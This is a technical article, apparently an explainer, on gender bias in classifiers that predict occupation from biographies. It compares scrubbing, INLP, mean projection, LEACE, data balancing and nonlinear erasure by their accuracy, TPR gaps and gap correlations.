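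So the probabilities reflect the base rates, and the amplification comes from turning them into yes-or-no answers. A woman with a 40% chance of being a surgeon adds 0.4 to the sum of the probabilities but nothing to the list of predicted surgeons. Male surgeons can also fall below 50%, but female surgeons do so more often because they start with a lower probability.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derive a formula for the effect. Let *p* be the true fraction of people in the commoner of two classes, and *D* the distance between the two bell curves for the evidence, measured in standard deviations (here 2). An ideal classifier then over-predicts the commoner class by

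$$B = 1 - p - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Among the women in the example, six in seven are physicians, and the formula gives an excess of 4.1 points: the classifier labels 89.8% of the women as physicians when 85.7% are. Among the men the excess is 2.6 points. It would be zero if the two occupations were equally common, and it grows as the texts become less informative. With three-quarters of people in one class and a distance of only half a standard deviation, the classifier would choose that class almost every time.

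Leino and colleagues call this part of amplification unavoidable because any correction makes the predictions less accurate. An employer might still gladly give up a little accuracy for a more representative list.

The same thing happens in real data. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial file of US voters in which a program guesses each person's race, mostly by choosing the most likely category. In North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register, the labels undercounted African-American voters by 28.2%. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this, and choosing the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9. Compared with the sums of the probabilities, choosing the most likely category undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. Dong and colleagues also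 prove that this bias can arise even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Drawing each label at random according to the probabilities would get the totals right on average, but more of the individual labels would be wrong.

Real classifiers can do worse than the ideal one. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, a common training method, overweights weak clues when data are scarce. If most of the weak clues point to one class, the classifier predicts that class too often, even when the two classes are equally common. More data reduces this effect, and removing the overweighted clues can reduce it without lowering accuracy. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, show mathematically how standard training can learn the traits of the majority and neglect those that matter only for the minority. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*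 (2024) relates the problem to group imbalance, label errors and design choices such as the number of parameters.

### Changing the imbalance and changing the words

If classifiers work this way, a stronger link between group and class in the training data should produce a larger gap. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with tweets, because they could set the imbalance themselves. They trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, which they had identified by emoji. They kept the numbers of happy and sad tweets equal, used as many tweets in African American English as in Standard American English, and changed only the mix of dialects within each class. In the 70% condition, for example, 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones were in African American English.

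| Larger group's share of each class | Accuracy | TPR gap before debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 19 points |
| 60% | 78% | 29 points |
| 70% | 81% | 38 points |
| 80% | 84% | 45 points |

The gap more than doubled. This is better evidence of cause than any comparison of occupations, because occupations differ in many ways besides their gender mix. The rise in accuracy also fits this explanation. An ideal classifier that scored 76% on balanced data would reach 84% in the last condition if it were also given the dialect, assuming the test tweets had the same mix.

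But the ideal classifier would have no gap in the balanced condition, and the real one had a gap of 19 points. Imbalance in the training tweets cannot explain that part of the gap. The classifier was built on a model that other researchers had trained on millions of tweets, and that model may have brought its own associations. The two groups may also express happiness and sadness in ways that are not equally easy to recognise.

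The most direct test for occupations is to change only the gender words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and ran the classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of people with the bag of words, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network.

The switches follow the pattern one would expect. Some male paralegals were labelled attorneys until their biographies said "she", and some female surgeons were labelled physicians or professors until theirs said "he". The most frequent switch for women was from model to rapper, at 14.7%. (The paper defines these figures as percentages of the people whose label the swap corrects. They are too small for that, since the figures for each occupation would have to add up to 100%, so they are probably percentages of all the women or men in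 the occupation.)

The swap tests only how the classifier responds to gender words. It can't show what the classifier would have done if the person had been of the other gender, because that person might have written a different biography even with the same career.

In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans controlled the influence of gender words more finely. They trained a bag-of-words classifier and then multiplied the weights of all its gender words by the same number. Larger multipliers generally widened the gaps, and negative ones reversed them. At zero, where the classifier ignored those words, most occupations still had a gap.

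### Web text or biographies?

A language model such as RoBERTa could learn the pattern during *pre-training*, when developers train it on a huge amount of general text, or later during *fine-tuning*, when they train it on examples of the task, here biographies. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which stage matters more. They used scrubbed biographies, so the classifier had to rely on subtler clues than pronouns.

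To measure bias from pre-training, they took sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse" and compared how strongly RoBERTa associated each pronoun with the occupation. To measure bias after fine-tuning, they divided women's TPR by men's. Then they fitted a regression, which estimates how far each of several factors goes with an outcome when the others stay fixed:

$$\ln\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{pronoun bias} + \beta_2 \times \pi + \text{adjustments}$$

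The share of women, π, comes from the biographies. The adjustments allow for differences between sentence templates and between model versions. R² is the fraction of the variation that the regression accounts for.

| Regression | Pronoun bias (β₁) | Share of women (β₂) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa, pronoun bias only | 0.043 | – | 0.03 |
| Ordinary RoBERTa, both factors | −0.068 | 0.485 | 0.50 |
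| RoBERTa without pre-training | −0.013 | 0.739 | 0.08 |
| All pre-trained versions together | −0.018 | 0.633 | 0.09 |

In the last row, a rise of 10 points in the share of women goes with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio. The researchers also debiased the model before fine-tuning, and a reduction in pronoun bias as large as the biggest they achieved for nurses goes with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio. For ordinary RoBERTa, pronoun bias alone explains almost none of the variation, and adding the share of women raises R² to 0.50.

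The published standard errors for the first two regressions are probably too small. These regressions have 140 observations, from 28 occupations and five sentence templates, but an occupation's TPR ratio is the same for every template, so there are only 28 outcomes. The second row also nearly restates the gap correlation, so it confirms that the TPR ratio follows the share of women but doesn't explain why.

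The experiments are more persuasive, and they suggest that pre-training has little effect on the gaps. Steed and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's pre-trained weights with random ones before fine-tuning it. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the original model. Debiasing the pre-trained word vectors also changed little, even at 50 times the normal strength. Chen and colleagues report something similar for Zari, a model pre-trained on text with the gender words swapped. After ordinary fine-tuning on biographies, its RMS gap was 8.4 points, compared with 7.9 for the standard model of the same design.

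This suggests that the gaps come from the biographies, but it doesn't show what the classifier learns from them. Steed and colleagues balanced the training data so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and the pattern hardly changed. If the classifier had learned only that surgeons are mostly men, balancing the data should have removed the gaps.

### Different careers and different words

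De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two other explanations for the gaps that remain after scrubbing. Men and women may present themselves differently, or they may specialise in different parts of the same occupation. Either difference could cause a classifier to miss more women without using their gender.

The example of the 2,200 doctors shows how easily this could happen. If gender is hidden from the classifier, everyone faces the same threshold. If female surgeons' biographies are also less typical of surgeons, with a mean of 1 instead of 2 on the logarithmic scale, the classifier would recognise about 50% of the women and 69% of the men. That gap of −19 points is almost the same as the one from statistical discrimination, so nobody could tell from the TPRs which of the two had caused it.

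Surgery does divide along these lines. In East, Central and Southern Africa, women make up 28% of both paediatric and plastic surgeons, but only 3% of cardiothoracic surgeons and 5% of orthopaedic surgeons, according to *The Evolution of the Specialist Surgeon Workforce*. Within orthopaedics, *Exploring gender disparities in academic orthopaedic surgery faculty* reports that women are 26.1% of US faculty in paediatrics and under 4% in spine surgery. A surgeon's biography about treating children may look more like a physician's than one about replacing hips, and it is more likely to be a woman's.

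*The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023) found such differences in millions of American CVs. Female lawyers used words like "family", "domestic" and "guardianship" more often than male lawyers, who used more words about intellectual property and personal injury. Among software developers, "requirements" and "tests" were more common in women's CVs, and "embedded" and "hardware" in men's.

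One analysis by Minot and colleagues comes close to measuring a gap without an occupation classifier. They used a general-purpose language model to compare people's descriptions of their jobs with official lists of what each occupation involves, and ranked the occupations by similarity. The true occupation tended to rank higher for men in computing and mathematical jobs, and higher for women in office and administrative jobs. Nobody had trained this system on who holds which job, yet in these two fields its rankings favoured the gender one would expect from the gap correlation. However, the researchers had to infer gender, and the language model may have learned stereotypes from its training text, so the result does not rule out bias in the system.

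The minority gender is probably harder to recognise because a classifier learns what is typical of an occupation mainly from the majority's biographies. For example, it learns what a typical surgeon's biography looks like mainly from men's, because there are more of them. Bachoc and colleagues describe this neglect of minority traits, which can happen even when no word in a biography identifies gender. Specialisation alone doesn't explain why the minority gender is at a disadvantage.

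### Statistical and causal gaps

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of gender words from everything else. They call the ordinary gap the *statistical* gap. To measure the *causal* gap, they made a female and a male version of every biography and compared the TPRs of the two. The versions differ only in gender words, so specialisation cannot affect the result.

| RMS gap, in points | Statistical | Causal |
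|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| BERT, trained on gender-swapped copies as well | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| ALBERT | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| ALBERT, trained on gender-swapped copies as well | 7.3 | 0.2 |

(ALBERT is a more compact relative of BERT. The gaps are smaller than in most studies because the researchers kept the first sentence of each biography, with the job title blanked out, and the models named the right occupation about 95% of the time.)

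Both kinds of gap correlate positively with the share of women. For the causal gap, this is good evidence that the classifiers use gender to predict occupation. But the causal gap is smaller than the statistical gap in nearly every occupation, and its RMS value is only a fifth as large for BERT and a third as large for ALBERT. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each biography to the training data, which teaches the model that gender words are uninformative, nearly eliminated the causal gap but left most of the statistical gap.

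In a few occupations, the statistical and causal gaps have opposite signs. For pastors, the statistical gap was +1.3 points and the causal gap was −8.8. Female gender words made the right answer less likely, yet female pastors were recognised slightly more often than male ones, so something else in their biographies must have helped. The signs were reversed for DJs, with a statistical gap of −11.5 points and a causal gap of +0.8.

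Specialisation and writing style may not explain the whole difference between the two gaps. Swapping "she" for "he" leaves "husband" and "women's college" unchanged, and a classifier can infer gender from those. After scrubbing, De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender correctly for 65.5% to 68.2% of people, in a test with equal numbers of women and men from each occupation. The words that best predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the occupation classifier gave these words more weight once the pronouns were removed. The causal gap therefore probably understates how much classifiers rely on gender.

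The two explanations also overlap because the same word can indicate both gender and occupation. "Guardianship", for example, is evidence that a person is a lawyer and that the lawyer is a woman. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, found the same overlap when they removed words that predict gender from 709,000 CVs sent to IT firms. They could remove much of the gender information, but beyond a certain point the screening program performed worse.

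### Equal recognition or equal precision

Hiding gender completely would solve the problem in the ideal example, where women and men write alike. But it would also make precision, the fraction of people labelled surgeon who are surgeons, much less equal.

| | TPR, women / men | Precision, women / men | Women's share of those labelled surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses gender | 54.1% / 74.3% | 75.7% / 80.7% | 13.4% |
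| Classifier ignores gender | 69.5% / 69.5% | 63.0% / 83.6% | 21.0% |

The classifier that ignores gender wrongly labels 6.8% of physicians as surgeons, whether they are women or men. But there are six female physicians for every female surgeon and only two male physicians for every male surgeon, so a larger share of the women labeled surgeons are actually physicians. These mistakes also raise women's share of the people labeled surgeons to 21%, though women are only 16.7% of actual surgeons.

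The odds that a label is right show why the conflict is hard to escape:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{surgeons}}{\text{physicians}} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

The false positive rate is the fraction of physicians whom the classifier labels as surgeons. The first ratio on the right is three times as large for men as for women. With equal TPRs, precision can be equal only if men's false positive rate is also three times women's. In the example, that would mean wrongly labelling about 136 more male physicians as surgeons, which would make the list less accurate without helping any of the women on it.

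*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that precision, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across groups unless the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. The base rate here is the fraction of each group in the class, such as the fraction of women who are surgeons. In the paper's example, the base rates are 50% and 30%. With one threshold for everyone, precision is similar in the two groups (73.1% and 68.5%), but the TPRs are 71.8% and 47.4%. Lowering the threshold for the second group makes the error rates almost equal but reduces that group's precision to about 54%.

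Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination, because when groups differ in their true probabilities, even perfectly accurate estimates of those probabilities produce them. They usually prefer to estimate each person's probability as well as possible, using gender if it helps, and apply the same threshold to everyone. The ideal classifier does this, and it misses 46% of the female surgeons and 26% of the male ones.

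Their argument is strongest when a false positive does serious harm, as when a judge jails someone who would not have committed a crime. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that in hiring, a gap in false positives may be more forgivable than a gap in TPRs. Equal TPRs therefore seem worth some loss of precision there.

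## What happens to the gaps and the correlation when a classifier is debiased?

The simplest way to make recognition more equal is to hide gender from the classifier, which De-Arteaga and colleagues did in 2019 by deleting words from the biographies. Most later methods instead change the model's internal numbers or its training data. They usually shrink the gaps and lower the gap correlation, but some of the improvement disappears when someone retrains part of the classifier, and a few methods have widened the gaps.

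### Scrubbing

Scrubbing lowered the correlation between the gaps and the share of women from 0.85 to 0.74 for the bag of words, from 0.86 to 0.71 for word embeddings and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the recurrent neural network. A straight line fitted to the share of women still accounted for at least half of the variation in the gaps.

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, measured what scrubbing costs. They trained a similar recurrent network on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. Scrubbing reduced its accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4% and its average gap, ignoring signs, from 9.1 to 7.0 points. Orgad and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.1%, the average gap from 8.5 to 7.2 points, and the correlation from 0.76 to 0.70. (They publish the sum of the 28 gaps, which gives the average when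 divided by 28.)

Scrubbing lowers accuracy by about one point and removes between a sixth and a quarter of the average gap. This is roughly what we would expect if much of the gap comes from subtler clues to gender that stay in the text, and from differences between women's and men's careers.

### Iterative nullspace projection

In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender from a model's vectors. A linear gender classifier multiplies each number in a biography's vector by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the further a biography lies along it, the more confidently the classifier guesses one gender. If **w** is that direction, scaled to length 1, one can disable the classifier by subtracting from each vector **x** the part that lies along **w**:

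$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

For example, if the gender classifier used only the first of three numbers, the vector (3, 1, 5) would become (0, 1, 5), and everyone would get the same gender score.

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new classifier can usually predict gender from another. The method therefore trains a classifier, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the more common gender. Ravfogel and colleagues call it *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), after the nullspace, the set of vectors that a classifier scores as zero. They used 100 rounds for the bag of words, 150 for word embeddings and 300 for BERT, whose standard version has vectors of only 768 numbers.

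Their one adjustment for occupations was to train the gender classifier in each round on biographies from a single occupation, chosen at random. They did this because TPR gaps compare people within an occupation, and gender may be detectable among nurses even if it is undetectable across the whole dataset. After the last round, they retrained the model's final layer, which predicts the occupation, on the altered vectors.

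With BERT, INLP reduced the RMS gap from 18.4 to 9.5 points and the correlation from 0.883 to 0.470, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With the bag of words, the correlation fell only to 0.670, but accuracy rose by about two points. Word embeddings gave similar results to BERT, with a correlation of 0.425 after INLP. This was well below the 0.71 after scrubbing, even though INLP left every "she" and "he" in the text. INLP can remove clues that are missing from a list of gender words.

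Debiasing also removes information other than gender. In the bag-of-words model, the weights that changed most were those of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but the weights of some words with no obvious connection to gender also changed a lot. The damage is easier to see in the experiment with happy and sad tweets, where the researchers controlled how strongly dialect and mood were correlated.

| Larger group's share of each class | Accuracy, before → after INLP | TPR gap, before → after INLP |
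|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 points |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 points |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 points |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 points |

In the first row, dialect doesn't help distinguish happy tweets from sad ones, and the untreated classifier is right 76% of the time. A method that removed only dialect should therefore leave accuracy at about 76% in every row. But removing dialect without also removing mood gets harder as the two become more closely linked. In the last two rows, accuracy after INLP is about ten points lower, so INLP has probably removed information about mood as well.

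INLP is meant to stop linear classifiers from reading an attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues say that this correlates with fairness on measures such as the TPR gap but does not guarantee it. More flexible classifiers can still read the attribute. After the researchers applied INLP to a set of word vectors, a small neural network could tell male-associated from female-associated words 85% of the time.

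### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argued that INLP takes far more steps than it needs. Their *mean projection* removes the direction between the average vector for women and the average vector for men, so that the two averages coincide. On word vectors, one such projection did what took INLP 12 to 14 rounds. For the biographies, they computed one direction per occupation, so they removed 28 directions instead of 100 to 300.

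Haghighatkhah and colleagues also asked what INLP's extra rounds were doing. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that word vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity after INLP, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Removing 35 random directions instead raised it to 0.447, and mean projection followed by removing 34 random directions raised it to 0.478. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender information.

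On the biographies, the two methods performed about equally well.

| | Accuracy | RMS gap | Gap correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, INLP | 73.6% | 10.3 points | 0.493 |
| Word embeddings, mean projection | 75.6% | 9.2 points | 0.522 |
| BERT, INLP | 74.7% | 6.5 points | 0.353 |
| BERT, mean projection | 75.2% | 8.7 points | 0.395 |

The differences between the two methods are too small to show which is better. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported an RMS gap of 9.5 points and a correlation of 0.470 for INLP on BERT with the same biographies, so two runs of INLP differ by more than the two methods do here.

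For the bag of words, the paper reports an RMS gap of 0.001 (a tenth of a point) after mean projection, and a correlation of 0.58. The two are compatible, since the correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the gaps, but a gap that small is not believable. The test set contains only about 34 female rappers, so one more correct answer raises women's TPR for rappers by about three points. Given the dataset's counts, even a perfectly fair classifier that recognised 70% of everybody would have an RMS gap of nearly 4 points by chance. The text describes the result as a 99.4% reduction, but that percentage follows from the same figure and so doesn't confirm it. A value of 0.1 would fit the other results, though this is a guess. The table probably contains at least one other error, since it gives BERT the same accuracy before debiasing as after INLP.

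Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the gap correlation as a measure of how much a classifier amplifies bias relative to an occupation's gender mix. For example, they consider a fall in women's predicted share from 20% to 15% worse than a fall from 48% to 43%. The correlation does not distinguish these cases because it is calculated without the gender shares in the output.

### LEACE

*LEACE* supplied the theory behind mean projection in 2023. It contains a proof that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at gender if, and only if, the average vectors for women and men are equal. There are many ways to make them equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least. Suppose **d** is the difference between the two averages, **m** is the average over everyone, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the vectors varies and how the numbers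 vary together. For two genders, the published formula then simplifies to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{d}\;\frac{\mathbf{d}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m})}{\mathbf{d}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{d}}$$

Each biography moves along **d**, as in mean projection, and the fraction determines how far. The fraction is essentially a gender score that gives more weight to reliable clues than to noisy ones, so a biography that reveals little about gender hardly moves.

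The method removes one dimension without repeated training, whereas INLP removed up to 300. On BERT vectors, it reduced the RMS gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and the correlation from 0.867 to 0.392. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

These figures depend on leaving the occupation classifier as it was. When the researchers refitted it to the altered vectors, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the RMS gap climbed back to 15.8 points. Almost two-thirds of the reduction was gone. They do not report the correlation after refitting. (The paper is unclear about how they trained the first classifier, but the comparison makes sense only if they trained it on the original vectors.)

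A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average scores of women and men across the whole dataset, while the gaps arise within occupations. After LEACE, any linear score has the same average for women as for men, including the score for "nurse". But about 9% of the women are nurses, compared with less than 1% of the men, so the averages can match only if women score lower than men in at least some occupations. Gender therefore remains partly predictable among people who do the same job, and a refitted classifier can use it. INLP also involves retraining but still halved the gap, perhaps because it removes gender one occupation at a time.

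### Balanced training data

Orgad and colleagues balanced the number of women and men for each occupation in RoBERTa's training data, either by discarding biographies of the more common gender (*subsampling*) or by repeating biographies of the less common one (*oversampling*). They trained each version of the model ten times from different random starting points.

Subsampling had a much larger effect than oversampling. It lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and the average gap from 8.5 to 5.7 points, with no loss of accuracy. Oversampling lowered the correlation only to 0.73.

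Orgad and colleagues then froze the language model and retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation for the subsampled model rose from 0.32 to 0.70, and its average gap rose from 5.7 to 7.7 points. They call such debiasing *superficial* because the language model's vectors still contained information about gender, which the final layer had only learned not to use.

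They propose a test that can reveal this in advance by measuring how easily a simple classifier can learn to predict gender from the vectors. The score was 4.1 for the ordinary model, 3.6 after subsampling and 1.7 after scrubbing, so subsampling had hardly changed the vectors. Retraining raised the scrubbed model's correlation only from 0.70 to 0.71. The two methods' results were very different before retraining but about the same afterwards.

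Keeping the balanced final layer preserves the improvement, but retraining on unbalanced data brings back the imbalance that subsampling was meant to remove. The risk is greater when people download a "debiased" language model and train a new final layer for their own purposes.

Orgad and colleagues also left the original RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it. With subsampled biographies, the correlation was 0.16 instead of 0.84. Oversampling also worked much better than it did when the whole model was trained, with a correlation of 0.44. One possible explanation is that a full language model can memorise the few female surgeons whose biographies are repeated, which a single layer is less able to do. Consistent with this explanation, gender was twice as easy to extract from the vectors of the fully trained, oversampled model as from those of the ordinary model.

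These results seem to conflict with those of Steed and colleagues, who found that balancing the training data hardly changed the pattern. But they had scrubbed pronouns from the biographies first. Orgad and colleagues left the pronouns in, so their model had more gender bias to remove.

Gaps in precision also shrank after subsampling. The trade-off between equal TPRs and equal precision didn't prevent this because the test set had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. An employer searching among real surgeons would still face the trade-off.

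### Debiasing that widened the gaps

The best-known early method for debiasing word vectors, from Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she". It removes that direction from neutral words such as "nurse" and keeps it in words meant to express gender. When Prost and colleagues, including Bolukbasi, tested the method on the biographies, the average gap grew from 9.1 to 11.9 points and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.7%. They do not report the gap correlation.

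They traced the problem to the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. In ordinary word vectors, each of these words leans slightly towards one gender, roughly at random. Together they drown out the few pronouns, so the average lean of a biography is a poor guide to the person's gender. Debiasing removes this noise and makes the pronouns stand out. A simple classifier could then identify gender correctly from the network's internal vectors 88% of the time, up from 86%.

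Their remedy, which they call *strong debiasing*, treats every word as gender-neutral and gives "he" and "she" the same vector. The average gap fell to 6.9 points, about the same as with scrubbing, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 81.7%. Strong debiasing hides which pronoun was used but keeps a pronoun in the sentence, whereas scrubbing removes it. Both steps of the method were necessary. Removing the gender direction from all words without merging pairs such as "he" and "she" increased the gap to 10.3 points, and merging the pairs alone reduced it to 8.0.

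Methods for today's language models can also backfire. Some change only the prompt, for example by telling the model not to rely on stereotypes or having it check its first answer for bias and answer again. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* compares several of them on Llama 3.1. On the biographies, one prompt method reduced the average TPR gap from 6.05 to 5.72 points but increased the RMS gap from 28.50 to 30.41.

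Positive and negative gaps must cancel out in the 2026 average, unlike in the one Prost and colleagues used, which ignores signs. No gap can exceed 100 points, so if the average of 6.05 ignored signs, the RMS gap could be at most the square root of 605, or 24.6, and the reported RMS gap is larger. A small improvement in such an average is weak evidence about how equally the model treats women and men. The rise in the RMS gap is more informative.

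In another test in the same study, the model fills in a pronoun in sentences about people with different occupations. Llama 3.1 chose the stereotypical pronoun 63% of the time and the other one 37%, a difference of 25 points. Self-Debiasing, in which the model checks its answer and then answers again, increased the difference to 71 points, but on the smaller Llama 3.2 it reduced the difference from 91 to 78 points. The method also raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 55% to 88% on questions that had no clear answer, where the right response was "unknown". Because the model had become more cautious in general, its accuracy fell from 91% to 73% on questions whose text did give the answer.

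In their own method, the researchers look for the neurons that contribute most to lopsided answers and hold their values constant, without changing the prompt. The two versions reduced the 25-point difference in pronouns to 5 points and 1 point.

### Nonlinear erasure

INLP, mean projection and LEACE all guard against linear classifiers only. Newer methods try to hide gender from neural networks too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose one called LEOPARD. Where LEACE makes the average vectors of women and men equal, LEOPARD tries to make the two whole distributions the same. It measures the difference between them with

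$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{woman},\text{woman}')} + \overline{k(\text{man},\text{man}')} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{woman},\text{man})}$$

Here *k* is the similarity between two biographies, which is 1 when their vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, and the bars denote averages over pairs. If women's biographies are no more similar to each other than to men's, and likewise for men, the terms cancel to zero. LEOPARD searches for the projection that minimizes this number while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions hides gender better but discards more of the other information in the biographies. The best version of LEOPARD applies LEACE first.

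Saillenfest and Lemberger's 2025 erasure method, LEOPARD, lowered the gap correlation from 0.84 to 0.13 and the RMS gap from 15.6 to 10.6 points when it kept 250 dimensions of BERT's vectors. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 70.1%. Proskurina and colleagues, who also studied the biographies, published only the gaps in 2026, not the correlation.

LEACE's smaller final gap and much smaller loss of accuracy were measured before the classifier was refitted, a step that undid most of the gain. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a new neural network on the altered vectors, so their result already includes that step and is more fairly compared with the refitted LEACE classifier, whose RMS gap was 15.8 points.

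With only 50 dimensions, the correlation was nearly zero (0.008) and the RMS gap was 8.2 points, but accuracy fell to 54.1%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM (to 55.6%) and KRaM (to 51.4%). A small gap is less impressive when accuracy is this low, because a classifier that predicted "professor" for everyone would have no gaps.

Saillenfest and Lemberger also report *demographic parity*, partly because they doubt that TPR gaps are a good guide when gender and occupation are closely linked. For each occupation, they calculate the absolute difference between the share of all women and the share of all men whom the classifier assigns to it, then add up these differences. The total fell from 0.57 to 0.40 with 250 dimensions and to 0.29 with 50.

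A lower score on this measure is not necessarily better, because women and men in the dataset do have different occupations. A perfect classifier would score about 0.45, calculated from the counts that Prost and colleagues print (with the column headings for women and men apparently swapped). The original classifier therefore exaggerated the overall difference between women's and men's occupations, and the version with 250 dimensions understated it. The total doesn't show which occupations were responsible, but unlike the gap correlation, it has a natural reference point for judging whether a classifier reflects the data.

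### The results side by side

The table gives each figure before and after debiasing. Gaps are RMS gaps in points, except where "mean" marks an average that ignores signs.

| Method | Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Gap correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Bag of words | – | – | 0.85 → 0.74 |
| Scrubbing | Word embeddings | – | – | 0.86 → 0.71 |
| Scrubbing | Recurrent network | – | – | 0.82 → 0.74 |
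| Scrubbing | Recurrent network, GloVe | 81.8% → 80.4% | 9.1 → 7.0 (mean) | – |
| Scrubbing | RoBERTa | 86.1% → 85.1% | 8.5 → 7.2 (mean) | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| INLP | Bag of words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 | 0.89 → 0.67 |
| INLP | Word embeddings | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 | 0.90 → 0.43 |
| INLP | BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | 0.88 → 0.47 |
| Mean projection | Bag of words | 77.6% → 76.7% | 18.2 → 0.1 (probably a misprint) | 0.90 → 0.58 |
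| Mean projection | Word embeddings | 77.9% → 75.6% | 17.2 → 9.2 | 0.89 → 0.52 |
| Mean projection | BERT | – → 75.2% | 15.3 → 8.7 | 0.85 → 0.40 |
| LEACE | BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 | 0.87 → 0.39 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | BERT | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 | – |
| Oversampling | RoBERTa | 86.1% → 85.2% | 8.5 → 7.7 (mean) | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| Subsampling | RoBERTa | 86.1% → 86.1% | 8.5 → 5.7 (mean) | 0.76 → 0.32 |
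| Subsampling, last layer retrained | RoBERTa | 86.1% → 85.3% | 8.5 → 7.7 (mean) | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| Debiased word vectors | Recurrent network, GloVe | 81.8% → 80.7% | 9.1 → 11.9 (mean) | – |
| Strongly debiased word vectors | Recurrent network, GloVe | 81.8% → 81.7% | 9.1 → 6.9 (mean) | – |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | BERT | 79.5% → 72.7% | 15.6 → 10.4 | 0.84 → 0.27 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | BERT | 79.5% → 70.1% | 15.6 → 10.6 | 0.84 → 0.13 |
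| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | BERT | 79.5% → 54.1% | 15.6 → 8.2 | 0.84 → 0.01 |

Comparisons between studies are rough. Before debiasing, the RMS gap for BERT ranges from 15.3 to 19.8 points even though the studies used nearly the same biographies, partly because the researchers put different kinds of classifiers on top of BERT. Correlations over only 28 occupations are also imprecise.

Comparisons within a study are safer, and they show that the gaps and the correlation do not always fall together. Oversampling reduced RoBERTa's average gap by a tenth and hardly changed the correlation. With LEOPARD, going from 350 dimensions to 250 cut the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women from 0.27 to 0.13, but the RMS gap stayed at about 10.5 points.

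## What can a lower correlation hide?

When Orgad and colleagues froze RoBERTa, the gaps averaged 5.8 points with subsampling and 5.5 with oversampling, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women was much lower with subsampling, at 0.16 against 0.44, so the gaps followed the share of women less closely but were no smaller.

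### Five invented occupations

The table starts with a classifier whose gaps mostly rise with the share of women, then changes them in four ways.

| Share of women | Original | Halved | Women's TPR down 5 | Unrelated | Overcorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −14 | −7 | −19 | +10 | +3 |
| 30% | −12 | −6 | −17 | 0 | +2 |
| 50% | +10 | +5 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 70% | +4 | +2 | −1 | −20 | −1 |
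| 90% | +12 | +6 | +7 | +20 | −2 |
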